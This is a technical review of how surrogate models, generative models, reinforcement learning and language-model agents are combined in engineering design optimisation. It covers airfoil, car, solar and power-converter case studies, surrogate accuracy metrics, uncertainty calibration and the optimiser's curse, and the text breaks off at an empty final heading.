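# Combining generative models, surrogate models and reinforcement learning in engineering design: methods and failure modes

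## The parts and how they are joined

Engineering design optimisation uses computers to search for a better version of a part, such as a lighter bracket or a wing section with less drag. An engineer describes the part by a set of numbers, a simulation calculates how a given version would perform, and an algorithm called an optimiser uses the results to pick the next version to try. Engineers have run such loops for decades. Machine learning is now used in every step. Learned models predict performance, propose shapes and choose the next change, and language models write whole designs or operate the other programs. These methods are attractive because they are fast, but there is a danger that the optimiser, which only improves a score, will raise it without making the real part any better.

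### The design problem

An airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, makes a convenient example. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a benchmark of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, describe its outline by 18 numbers. These are the design variables, and one set of values for them is one design. The objective is the quantity to improve, here the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D). Constraints are limits that a design has to respect, such as a minimum thickness, so that a spar fits inside, or a cap on the pitching moment, the tendency of the airflow to rotate the wing nose-up or nose-down. A design that respects all of them is feasible. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Aircraft Design Optimization* (2026) gives the standard form:

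$$\min_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0,\quad h_j(x) = 0,\quad x_{lb} \le x \le x_{ub}$$

Here $x$ is the list of design variables, $f$ the objective, $g_i$ and $h_j$ the inequality and equality constraints, and $x_{lb}$ and $x_{ub}$ the lowest and highest values each variable may take. To maximise L/D, one minimises its negative.

Engineers often fold the constraints into the objective. One example score from Fazliani and colleagues is L/D minus a weight times the pitching moment, plus a fixed bonus if the thickness is between 8 and 24 per cent of the airfoil's length. This is convenient, but it is a different problem from one with a hard limit, because a design outside the thickness range loses only the bonus, and a large enough gain in L/D will outweigh that loss.

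### What a simulation computes and costs

Finite-element analysis is the usual method for solid parts. It divides the part into a mesh of small elements, solves the equations of equilibrium for how far each point moves under load, and calculates strains and stresses from those movements. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the air or water around the part into cells and solves for velocity and pressure in each. Summing the pressure and friction over the part's surface gives lift and drag. Every new design needs a new or deformed mesh, a new solution and a new reading of the results before the optimiser can take its next step.

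The computing time for that step varies enormously. Fazliani and colleagues report that XFOIL, a program that simplifies the flow around a two-dimensional section, needs about half a second per airfoil on one processor core, while their CFD run for a three-dimensional delta wing needs about 450 core-hours. A search with 3,000 such runs, the number of evaluations in their example script, would occupy a 128-core machine for more than fourteen months. Nonlinear structural simulations are also slow. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) put the normal budget of such a study at tens of simulations, since each takes hours.

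Optimisers use up these budgets quickly. An optimiser that changes one variable at a time to estimate slopes needs 19 simulations for one gradient of the 18-variable airfoil. An adjoint solver computes the whole gradient with roughly the computation of one extra simulation, regardless of the number of variables, but it requires a differentiable solver, which only the airfoil task in the benchmark has. Most campaigns can therefore run between tens and a few thousand reference evaluations, the simulations or tests whose results they take as true, and must get the rest of their guidance from methods that use fewer resources.

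### Surrogates, generators, policies and agents

The faster substitute for a simulation is usually a surrogate, a model fitted to data that predicts what the simulation would return. The idea goes back to the response surfaces of the 1950s, when statisticians fitted simple polynomials to a few planned experiments and looked for the best settings on the fitted surface. Gaussian processes, which attach an uncertainty to each prediction, and neural networks came later. *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (2026) points out that a surrogate is defined by its function rather than its size. Sharpe and Hansman's *NeuralFoil* (2025) describes a neural network that analyzes an airfoil in about a millisecond, some 400 times faster than XFOIL.

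A generator is a model that learns from existing designs and produces new ones that resemble them. Its predecessor, topology optimisation, dates from the late 1980s and does not learn from examples. It divides a space into elements, treats the density of material in each as a design variable, and finds where material is most useful. Software vendors built on it to sell "generative design" tools, in which the user enters loads and limits and receives a range of candidates. Learned generators include generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces designs and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and diffusion models, which turn random noise step by step into a plausible shape. According to the aircraft review, the main advantage of generators is that they produce only realistic airfoils, which avoids simulating wavy outlines that nobody would build.

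Reinforcement learning was developed largely for control problems and games. It trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state. Each action receives a reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more. For the airfoil, the state could be the current shape, the action a small change to some of the 18 variables, and the reward the resulting change in L/D. Training may take a very large number of such steps, but the trained policy may also work on similar problems, whereas an ordinary optimiser would start each one from scratch.

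Finally, an agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The nanophotonics review lists the parts of the loop as planning, memory, tools, observations and a stopping criterion. The language model does not have to predict any physics, because it can leave that to a surrogate or a solver. *Intelligent Design 4.0* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as the latest stage in a sequence that began with the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, followed by task-specific machine learning and then single large pretrained models.

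In *Artificial Intelligence in Generative Design*, Peckham, Raines and colleagues (2025) classified 88 papers by the role of machine learning. It served as a surrogate in 43 papers, and 28 of the 88 paired a surrogate with a genetic algorithm, an optimiser that breeds and mutates a population of designs. In 35 papers, a learned model, most often a generative adversarial network, produced the design directly. Reinforcement learning appeared in three. The reviewers included only the papers they judged most relevant, so the counts don't cover the whole field. They searched the literature in March 2024, before most of the work with language-model agents.

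### Ways of joining them

A surrogate can score the designs that a generator produces. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026), simulating one design takes about 96 core-hours, far too long to check thousands of candidates, so three small neural networks predict the three performance figures instead. The same networks also label extra designs for the generators' training set. This saves a great deal of computing, but because the same surrogates are used to train and evaluate the generators, the evaluation would not reveal an error that the networks make consistently. The only safeguard is the networks' accuracy on real simulations, which the study measured on 295 held-out designs.

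The generator can also supply training data for the surrogate. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares surrogates trained on 500 randomly sampled shapes with one trained on 500 samples from a diffusion model. Many of the random shapes were physically unrealistic and of little use for training. The surrogate trained on generated shapes agreed closely with CFD on the designs the optimiser visited (an R² of about 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement) and led to a better final design.

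When a policy searches for a design, a surrogate or simulator supplies its reward. The policy can be a language model. *LLMs for Engineering* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on a trajectory simulator to train language models that had considerable knowledge of rocketry but used simulation feedback poorly. The paper reports that the trained models surpass human experts, though only in the simulator.

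A language model can also write designs without further training, while a simulator scores them. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model rewrites the program that generates a solar-panel structure, a simulator calculates the energy the structure would collect in a day, and promising programs go back to the model for another rewrite. Because the design is a program, the search can move from a table-like arrangement to a sawtooth roof, which it could not do by adjusting a fixed list of dimensions. *NeutronGym* (2026) sets up a similar loop for neutron instruments and checks that each design is valid before scoring its physics, so impossible instruments get no credit.

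An agent with tools does less of the designing itself and decides when to call the surrogate, when to run a simulation and which optimiser to start. Starostina and colleagues cite an electric-motor case in which agents combined surrogate predictions with finite-element runs and outperformed a search that used only finite-element runs on the same budget. Agents can also build the surrogate. In *AutoSurrogate* (2026), four agents inspect a set of underground-flow simulations, choose a network architecture and train it with little human input.

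Another combination, in which a language model proposes a design and reinforcement learning refines it, is more often described than carried out. *NeutronGym* credits a study of particle detectors by Zoccheddu and colleagues with doing this, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes the same study as a comparison of language models with reinforcement learning that leaves the hybrid for future work. The closest implementation is in *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning as the baseline. There, a language model proposes detector layouts, and a conventional trust-region optimiser, which searches only a small neighbourhood at each step, refines each valid layout for 100 iterations. The hybrid may well prove useful, but it should not yet count as an established method.

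### The ladder of evidence

All these arrangements have something that proposes designs and something that scores them thousands of times, and the scorer inside the loop is seldom the best one available. It therefore matters a great deal which model stands behind a reported gain. For the airfoil the rungs look like this, with the simulation times that Fazliani and colleagues measured:

| Rung | Airfoil example | One evaluation | What can still be wrong |
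|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Neural network fitted to XFOIL results | About 1 millisecond | The fit, above all for shapes unlike the training data |
| Reduced simulation | XFOIL | About half a second | The simplified physics |
| High-fidelity simulation | CFD of a complete swept wing | About 50 minutes on one GPU | The mesh, the turbulence model, any effect left out |
| Physical test | Wind tunnel or flight | A built model and test time | Measurement error, conditions that nobody tested |

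Whether a model counts as high-fidelity depends on what it is compared with. Fazliani and colleagues treat XFOIL as the high-fidelity check for their airfoil tasks, though an aerodynamicist would call it a simplified model. Similarly, a stent study can optimise on a two-hour model of the expansion alone, then confirm one design on a model of the full deployment that takes 17 to 39 hours. Sometimes no higher-fidelity model is available. The benchmark's car task relies on 12,000 CFD results precomputed under a restricted licence, so its users cannot simulate a new car.

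Few studies check their designs at every level of fidelity. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), which optimises an aircraft's shape together with its control, comes close. It uses a surrogate to guide the search, XFOIL to check the final designs, and test flights to add physical evidence. Higher-fidelity checks do not always give an answer, however, and XFOIL failed to return a result for some of the final designs.

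### Gains that are not real

An optimiser can raise its score without improving the part in three ways, and they need different remedies.

Surrogate exploitation means that the optimiser improves the predicted performance by taking advantage of the surrogate's errors. In the study of shape and control, the unconstrained optimiser moved to designs for which the surrogate's confidence measure fell to nearly zero. When a constraint kept confidence at 0.97, the median error against XFOIL was 3.5 per cent. In the benchmark's car task, every optimiser found designs with very low predicted drag, and every winning car had an implausibly drooping rear. Fazliani and colleagues think surrogate exploitation is the likely cause, and they are probably right, but nobody has run CFD to measure how much of the gain was false.

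Optimising on a surrogate does not always give a misleading result. Sharpe and Hansman optimised an airfoil on *NeuralFoil*, analysed the result in XFOIL and found it about as good as one optimised on XFOIL directly. Fazliani and colleagues, using the same surrogate, found errors of at most 2.7 per cent for the best designs in a drag task but about 9 per cent when the objective was the lift-to-drag ratio. The difference arose partly because a ratio can amplify the errors in its two terms, and partly because the search had reached the edge of the region where the surrogate is reliable. Searches tend to end up there for statistical reasons, even when the surrogate's average error is small.

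In simulator exploitation, a design scores well on a real solver because of an error in that solver. Some of Brenner and colleagues' solar structures consisted of slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of each other. The ray tracer, which checks for shadows only at discrete points, missed the shadows between them and counted the same sunlight several times. Leaving physics out of a solver can have the same effect. This solar model counts only direct sunlight, so a structure's advantage over other designs might shrink under a hazy sky.

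A specification loophole lets a design satisfy the objective and limits as written even though the engineer cannot use it. This can happen without any error in the calculation. Sharpe and Hansman compared their optimised airfoil with the expert design for *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft from MIT, and found that theirs had a concave stretch of surface that the expert had avoided. The aircraft's skin was a thin film of Mylar shrunk over ribs, and it would have lifted off the concave stretch and formed a bubble. XFOIL's analysis of the concave shape may have been correct, but the optimisation problem did not account for the Mylar skin.

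The last two can be hard to tell apart. An earlier batch of solar designs had panels floating in mid-air, which could be described as either missing gravity in the simulator or a missing support requirement in the rules. A practical test is whether a more exact calculation of the same quantity would remove the gain. Finer ray tracing would have exposed the slivers, but even a perfect optical calculation would still have favoured the floating panels, so they count as a loophole. Brenner and colleagues closed it by requiring every panel to connect to the ground.

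Machine-learning papers such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tend to call all of these failures reward hacking, and often cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Separating the failures is more useful to someone running a design campaign. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists reward loopholes and simulator bugs separately, each with its own check. Running the solver on the chosen design exposes surrogate exploitation. It does not expose simulator exploitation, because the same solver repeats the same mistake, so detecting that requires a finer mesh, a different solver or a physical test. A design that exploits a reward loophole can pass every simulation and be caught only when someone inspects its shape and questions whether it could stand up.

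## Building a surrogate and measuring its error

To build a surrogate, engineers choose its inputs and outputs, decide which designs to simulate, run the simulations, fit a model to the results, and test the model on designs that were not used to fit it. The simulations usually take most of the computing time, so a mistake in the first two steps is slow to fix.

### Inputs, outputs and samples

The inputs must include everything that changes the result from one simulation to the next. If the angle of attack varies across the data but is not an input, the same input has several correct answers and no model can fit them all. Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) tested this on delta wings in *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*. Relative to the size of the true flow field, the error was 45 per cent for a surrogate that received only the shape and 7 per cent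 for one that also received the flight condition. Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *AeroZoo*, an NVIDIA data set of 3,815 flow solutions, when they withheld the conditions at the walls, inlets and outlets. One network's velocity error averaged 90 per cent of the inlet speed without these conditions, twice the error from assuming uniform flow everywhere, and 15 per cent with them.

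The surrogate's outputs should cover the objective and every constraint, in a form that is easy to fit. If the goal is a voltage gain close to 0.25, for example, it is better to predict the gain and then calculate its distance from 0.25 than to predict the distance directly. The distance has a kink at 0.25, which makes it hard to fit near the values the optimiser is searching for. Taking logarithms helps when a few results are far larger than the rest.

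A regular grid of designs quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With three values for each of the airfoil's 18 variables, it would need 387 million simulations. Latin hypercube sampling is the usual alternative. For 200 simulations, it divides each variable's range into 200 equal intervals and places the designs so that each interval contains exactly one. This covers each variable evenly on its own, but most combinations of values remain far from any sample.

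Adaptive sampling, or active learning, starts from a smaller batch of simulations. The engineer fits a first surrogate, simulates the design where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, adds the result to the data and refits. Pan, Mason and Matar (2021) write in *Data-Centric Engineering*, a review of methods that combine simulation with machine learning, that this produces better surrogates from fewer simulations. However, the simulations have to run one after another or in small batches, and the choice of designs is only as good as the uncertainty estimate.

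Some simulations will fail, and the failures tend to occur under similar conditions. Of the 4,360 cases that Sharpe and colleagues planned, 208 failed their checks and 337 ran out of time. 230 of the timeouts were in the highest tenfold range of Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow. The data left for fitting a surrogate therefore include fewer of these difficult flows, so it is worth recording which cases failed.

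The successful runs also contain numerical error. When Sharpe and colleagues refined the mesh by a factor of 1.5 in nine cases, the velocity changed by an average of 1.4 per cent of the inlet speed. There is little point in reducing a surrogate's error far below such a figure, because the surrogate would then be reproducing errors caused by the mesh as much as the flow itself.

### Gaussian processes

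A Gaussian process predicts a new design's result from the results of similar designs. A function called the kernel, $k(x,x')$, sets how strongly the results of two designs should be related. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right)$$

where $a$ is the typical size of the variation in the result and $\ell_j$ is the distance over which variable $j$ has to change before the result changes much. Given $n$ simulated designs, the predictive mean and variance for a new design $x$ are

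$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_x$$

Here $y$ is the vector of the $n$ results minus their average, $K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between the simulated designs, $k_x$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each simulated design, $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in the results, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The software usually chooses $a$, $\ell_j$ and $\sigma_n$ to make the observed data as probable as possible.

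After a single noise-free simulation, the prediction at the simulated design equals the result and the variance is zero. One length $\ell$ away, the kernel has dropped to 61 per cent of its maximum, so the prediction deviates from the average by 61 per cent as much as the result does, and the standard deviation has risen to 80 per cent of $a$. Three lengths away, the prediction is almost back at the average and the simulation provides practically no information.

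The variance depends on the sample locations and the kernel settings, and its formula does not include the results $y$. A surprising result therefore widens the uncertainty nearby only if refitting changes those settings. If a kernel suited to smooth functions is used and the real function has a jump, the interval will be too narrow at the jump.

Gaussian processes suit studies with tens to a few thousand simulations and a moderate number of variables. The computing time for the matrix calculation grows with the cube of the number of simulations, $n$, so ten times as many simulations take about a thousand times as long.

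### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree divides the design space into boxes and predicts one constant value in each. A random forest averages many trees grown on different resamples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining error. Tree ensembles handle jumps in the output and discrete choices such as the material or the number of bolts well, and they need little tuning. But their predictions are flat beyond the edge of the data, and they give an optimiser no useful gradient.

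*PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026), which ranks 66 models on engineering data, cites earlier findings that boosted trees are the most accurate on larger tables. On the smallest tables, a pretrained "in-context" model does better. It takes the whole training table as input and predicts new rows without further fitting.

A neural network that takes the design variables as input gives a smooth prediction with an exact gradient, and it can use far more data than a Gaussian process. It also has more settings to tune, and two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can predict different values in regions with few samples.

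The models described so far predict a few numbers from a fixed list of variables. Others predict a whole field, such as the pressure at every point on a car. A graph network treats the mesh as a set of connected points and repeatedly updates each point's state from those of its neighbours. Neural operators learn a mapping from one function to another, for example from a shape and its boundary conditions to a flow field, and depend less on a particular grid. Many recent field models are transformers, in which every part of the shape can influence every other. An engineer can calculate several quantities from one predicted field, and the designs do not need to share a parameterisation.

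In *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, Kunz and Choudhary (2026) predicted the stress in flat parts with holes. Their graph network used the distances between neighbouring points instead of absolute coordinates. In the best case, it reached an R² above 0.97 for an unseen shape and load, compared with 0.01 to 0.86 for tree ensembles and a nearest-neighbour method. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks and Physics Informed Learning* (2025) reports that graph networks also outperformed grid-based networks on I-beams.

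The errors in a predicted field are rarely spread evenly. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026), a study of concrete, found the largest errors where the stones meet the cement matrix, which is also where the strain concentrates. The average error over the whole volume can therefore be low even when the predicted peak strain, which may decide whether the part cracks, is wrong.

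### Large pretrained surrogates

According to Lee and colleagues, industrial surrogates are typically trained on tens to a few hundred simulations. *Fluid Intelligence* (2025) notes that most published industrial data sets each serve one use and one simulation setup. Pretraining is an attempt to reuse data from other problems.

Zhou and colleagues trained one model on about 70,000 flow simulations from six public data sets of cars and wings, then fine-tuned it on a few simulations from other data sets. The table gives the average error over four pressure, friction and velocity fields, as a fraction of each field's magnitude.

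| New problem | Pretrained, no new data | Pretrained, 8 new simulations | No pretraining, 8 new simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified car body | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Submarine | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Combat aircraft | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Airliner with high-lift wing | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The table's comparison favors pretraining, because the model without it had only 400 training steps. When both models had 4,000 steps, the pretrained one still needed only 4 to 8 simulations to match what the other achieved with 64. The predictions in the main results were also scaled using the average and spread of the new data set, which an engineer with eight simulations would have to estimate. Without any new simulations, the pretrained model was of little use, and on the airliner it did worse than an untrained network.

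Sharpe and colleagues set a harder test, in which shapes, enclosures, boundary conditions and Reynolds numbers all vary. Their best model had a mean velocity error of 8.2 per cent of the inlet speed, about six times the change from refining the mesh. More data may help more than a bigger model. On a separate set of car simulations, increasing a network from 20 to 354 million parameters changed its error by less than 3 per cent, whereas each doubling of the training data cut the error by about 12 per cent.

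A trained surrogate is far faster than simulation if the computing time spent on its training data is ignored. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models on 8,150 car simulations that had taken more than three million CPU-hours, or roughly 370 per car. The most accurate model predicts the pressure at 10,000 surface points in 31 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, with a relative error of 13.6 per cent. The slightly less accurate Transolver models take between one and two seconds to predict every point on the full mesh. That is close to a million times less than the simulation, although the ratio compares GPU time with processor-core time. A team that has to generate its own data saves computing time only once the surrogate has replaced more simulations than were needed to train it.

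### What the accuracy figures mean

The most common accuracy figure is R², the coefficient of determination. For true results $y_i$ with average $\bar y$ and predictions $\hat y_i$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. R² measures a model's errors relative to the spread of the results in the test set, so the same errors give a higher R² on a more varied set of designs. The typical error is the standard deviation of the results multiplied by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. If the lift-to-drag ratios in a test set have a standard deviation of 20, an R² of 0.96 leaves a typical error of 4. A model with that error is accurate enough to separate good airfoils from bad ones, but not to choose between two good ones whose ratios differ by 1.

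The mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error have the same units as the result, so an engineer can compare them directly with the improvement they want from the campaign. Root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight, but percentiles show them best. For the most accurate model in *CarBench*, the median pressure error was 6.2 m²/s² (pressure divided by air density), but the error exceeded 78 m²/s² at one point in a hundred.

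Rank correlation measures whether the surrogate puts designs in the right order. Spearman's version, for $n$ designs without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a design's predicted and true rank. A surrogate that overestimates every design by the same amount still scores a perfect 1. This does no harm when choosing the best of a pool, but it could be serious for a stress limit. The figure is also insensitive at the top of the list. If a surrogate reversed the order of the best ten designs out of 1,000 and ranked the rest correctly, $\rho$ would still be 0.999998. For a design campaign, it is more informative to calculate the error and the ranking among the best designs separately.

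All these figures should come from held-out designs, which are not used to fit the model or choose its settings. Variants of one shape should stay on the same side of the split so that the model isn't tested on near-copies of its training data. Published rankings can't replace this test, because the best model can depend on the amount of training data, as Lee and colleagues found in six of their seven tasks.

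A held-out test estimates the average error on designs like the training data. It cannot reveal errors in the simulation, and its result may not hold for other designs. One of the car models, Transolver, had an R² of 0.96 on the ordinary test set. R² fell to 0.61 when Elrefaie and colleagues trained it only on estate cars and notchbacks (saloons with a distinct boot) and tested it on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. That training set had only 2,231 cars, which may explain part of the drop.

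A surrogate can stay accurate on some kinds of new design and lose accuracy on others. The same model, trained on estates and fastbacks, predicted notchbacks with an R² of 0.95. When Sharpe and colleagues withheld a family of shapes from training, the error barely changed, but withholding enclosures or layouts of boundary conditions raised it by a factor of 3.8 to 8.4. Engineers can test this on their own data by withholding a whole region, such as the best-performing designs, instead of a random tenth.

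### Uncertainty and its calibration

An average error applies to the test set as a whole, whereas an optimiser needs to know how far to trust the prediction for one particular design. The Gaussian process supplies this through $s(x)$. For neural networks, the usual method is an ensemble of $M$ networks trained from different random starting weights. Its prediction is their average, and its uncertainty is the spread among them:

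$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad s^2(x) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The spread of the networks' predictions is large where the data do not constrain them. It can still be small where all the networks are wrong, because they are trained on the same data and usually have the same architecture.

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its intervals contain the true result at the stated rate. To test this, one calculates a 90 per cent interval, roughly $\mu \pm 1.64s$, for each held-out design and counts how many intervals contain the true result. With 200 designs the count should be about 180, with a standard deviation of about four. If it is only 150, the surrogate is overconfident, and the simplest correction is to multiply every $s$ by a constant chosen on a separate set of designs. Intervals can be too wide for easy designs and too narrow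 for hard ones and still be right on average. Sorting the designs by $s$ and counting within each group can reveal this. These checks and corrections do not guarantee good intervals for designs unlike those in the test.

Papers also report the uncertainty in a model's average error. *CarBench* gives its leading error as 0.1358 ± 0.0024, where the ± 0.0024 describes how precisely 1,154 test cars determine the average. It does not give the likely error for any one car.

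### A carefully fitted surrogate that failed

*EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025), which presents a library of design problems with their simulators, describes a case in which careful fitting was not enough. The task is to design a power converter, a circuit that changes one direct-current voltage into another. The circuit's layout is fixed, and the ten variables are six capacitances, three inductances and the fraction of time the switches are on. The two objectives are to bring the ratio of output to input voltage as close as possible to 0.25 and to minimize the ripple, the fluctuation of the output voltage relative to its average. The circuit simulator NgSpice takes about 0.66 seconds per design.

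The data were 13,824 simulations in three equal parts. The first covered the corners of the design space, with every capacitor and inductor at its minimum or maximum value. The second used random sampling and the third used Latin hypercube sampling. Felten and colleagues shuffled the three parts together and used 70 per cent of the simulations for training, 20 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing.

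They fitted separate neural networks to the voltage ratio and the ripple, after taking logarithms and rescaling to limit the influence of extreme values. An automatic search over network size, learning rate and other settings trained 450 networks for each output. With the best settings, they then built ten ensembles of seven networks for each output and used the average of each ensemble's predictions, but not their spread.

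They ran NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives, on each pair of ensembles, with 500 designs over 100 generations. The algorithm searches for the Pareto front, the trade-off curve of designds for which neither objective can improve without making the other worse. All ten runs produced a coherent curve. When they re-simulated the same designs in NgSpice, the results diverged sharply from the predicted curves, with systematic offsets in every run. In all ten runs, a statistical test comparing the two sets of points rejected the hypothesis that predicted and simulated values came from the same distribution, with the smallest p-value it could return (0.001). The test does not measure how much performance an engineer would have lost, but the same result in all ten runs makes bad luck with one training run an unlikely explanation.

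Felten and colleagues attribute most of the error to the ripple. Diodes and switches make it jump after small changes in a component, and designs that oscillate violently are rare in the data. The circuit's mix of fast and slow parts produces sharp transitions, and the simulator adds small numerical errors. These explanations are plausible but untested. The settings search also selected the largest networks allowed, which Felten and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. It could equally mean that the permitted range was too small.

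Averaging seven networks reduced the random differences between them but could not remove an error they shared. The random split did not guard against this error either, because the test designs came from the same sampling plan as the training designs, while NSGA-II selected designs for their predicted performance, which favours errors even when R² is high. Neural surrogates can work, since the same general approach has matched simulated trade-off curves in turbomachinery, but they learn a smooth response much more easily than one with jumps.

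The failure was easy to discover because NgSpice is fast. Re-evaluating a full population of 500 designs takes less than six minutes, and running the whole genetic search on it would take about nine hours on one processor core. Checking 500 designs for the delta wing in the previous section would take 225,000 core-hours, so a campaign like that can check only a few of the designs its surrogate recommends.

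## Why an optimiser finds the surrogate's errors

The genetic algorithm in the power-converter study scored 50,000 designs on its surrogates and kept those with the best predictions. Two effects, selection and extrapolation, make a search like this likely to end on designs whose predictions are wrong. Selection has this effect because the highest of many imperfect predictions tends to be an overestimate, even if every candidate resembles the training data. Extrapolation occurs because a search that follows the surrogate moves away from the training data, and the errors usually grow as it does. This can mislead even a search that considers only a handful of designs.

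### Selection

The champion is the design that the surrogate ranks first in a pool of candidates, and its over-prediction is its predicted performance minus its true performance. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same situation in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero.

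The proof takes one line. Let $f$ be the true value, $\hat f$ the estimate, $x^*$ the option that is truly best and $\hat x$ the champion. Then

$$E[\hat f(\hat x)] \;\ge\; E[\hat f(x^*)] \;=\; f(x^*) \;\ge\; E[f(\hat x)]$$

The first step holds because the champion has the highest estimate, the second because the estimates are unbiased, and the third because no option is truly better than $x^*$.

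Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected shortfall is about 2. The choice does no harm here, since all the options are equally good, but the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

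Real differences between the options weaken the effect. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler give the expected disappointment for three options with evenly spaced true values. It is 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, and 0.07 when they differ by three. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33 per cent with no spacing to 73 per cent at one standard deviation and 98 per cent at three. The original 2006 article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse fades more slowly than that article implied.

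### A worked example with 1,000 candidates

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate designs whose true performance has a standard deviation $\tau$ of 4 per cent. For every design, the surrogate's error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation $s$ of 3 per cent. Assume that true performance and error are both normally distributed, and that each design's error is independent of its true performance and of the other designs' errors.

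A prediction is the sum of the true value and the error, so the predictions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ per cent. The highest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages

$$c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of that distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. This gives 0.85 for three draws, as above, and 3.24 for 1,000. The champion's predicted performance is therefore about $3.24 \times 5 = 16$ per cent above the average.

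Only part of that is real. For normal variables, the expected true value of a design is its prediction (measured from the average) times the shrinkage factor $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, the share of the predictions' variance that comes from true differences. Here the factor is $16/25 = 0.64$, and the champion is truly about 10 per cent above the average. In general,

$$\text{predicted gain} = c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{true gain} = c_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

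The table applies these formulas to surrogates of different quality. The second column gives the R² that each surrogate would have on a random sample of the candidates.

| Surrogate error | R² | Champion's predicted gain | Champion's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.8% | 0.96 | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| 3% | 0.44 | 16.2% | 10.4% |
| 9% | −4.1 | 31.9% | 5.3% |

As the surrogate gets less accurate, the predicted gain rises and the true gain falls. A team that compared surrogates by the predicted performance of the design each one ranks highest would therefore choose the least accurate surrogate. With an error of 3 per cent, the team loses 2.6 percentage points of performance by picking the wrong design and overestimates the performance of the design it picked by 5.8 points.

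In the second row, a surrogate with an R² of 0.96 over-predicts the gain of the design it ranks highest by only half a percentage point, so under these assumptions selection alone cannot explain a large failure of an accurate surrogate. With an error of 3 per cent, widening the search from 1,000 candidates to a million raises both the predicted gain, to 24 per cent, and the true gain, to 16 per cent.

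Both conclusions depend on the errors being normally distributed and equally large everywhere. Suppose the surrogate with the 0.8 per cent error also over-predicts one design in a thousand by a further 20 per cent. Its R² is still 0.935. A pool of 100 candidates usually contains none of these faulty predictions, and the top-ranked design has a true gain of about 10 per cent. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of them is almost certain to rank first. Its predicted gain is about 26 per cent but its true gain is about 6 per cent, so the larger pool produces a worse design than the smaller one.

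The independence assumption also matters, because some surrogates already apply the shrinkage. A Gaussian process with the right kernel settings, for example, predicts the average true value of designs like the one it is given, so selection causes no over-prediction on average. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction. But the correction needs the right values of $\tau$ and $s$ for the champion, and a held-out test measures $s$ only for designs like the training data.

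### Accuracy and the quality of the choice

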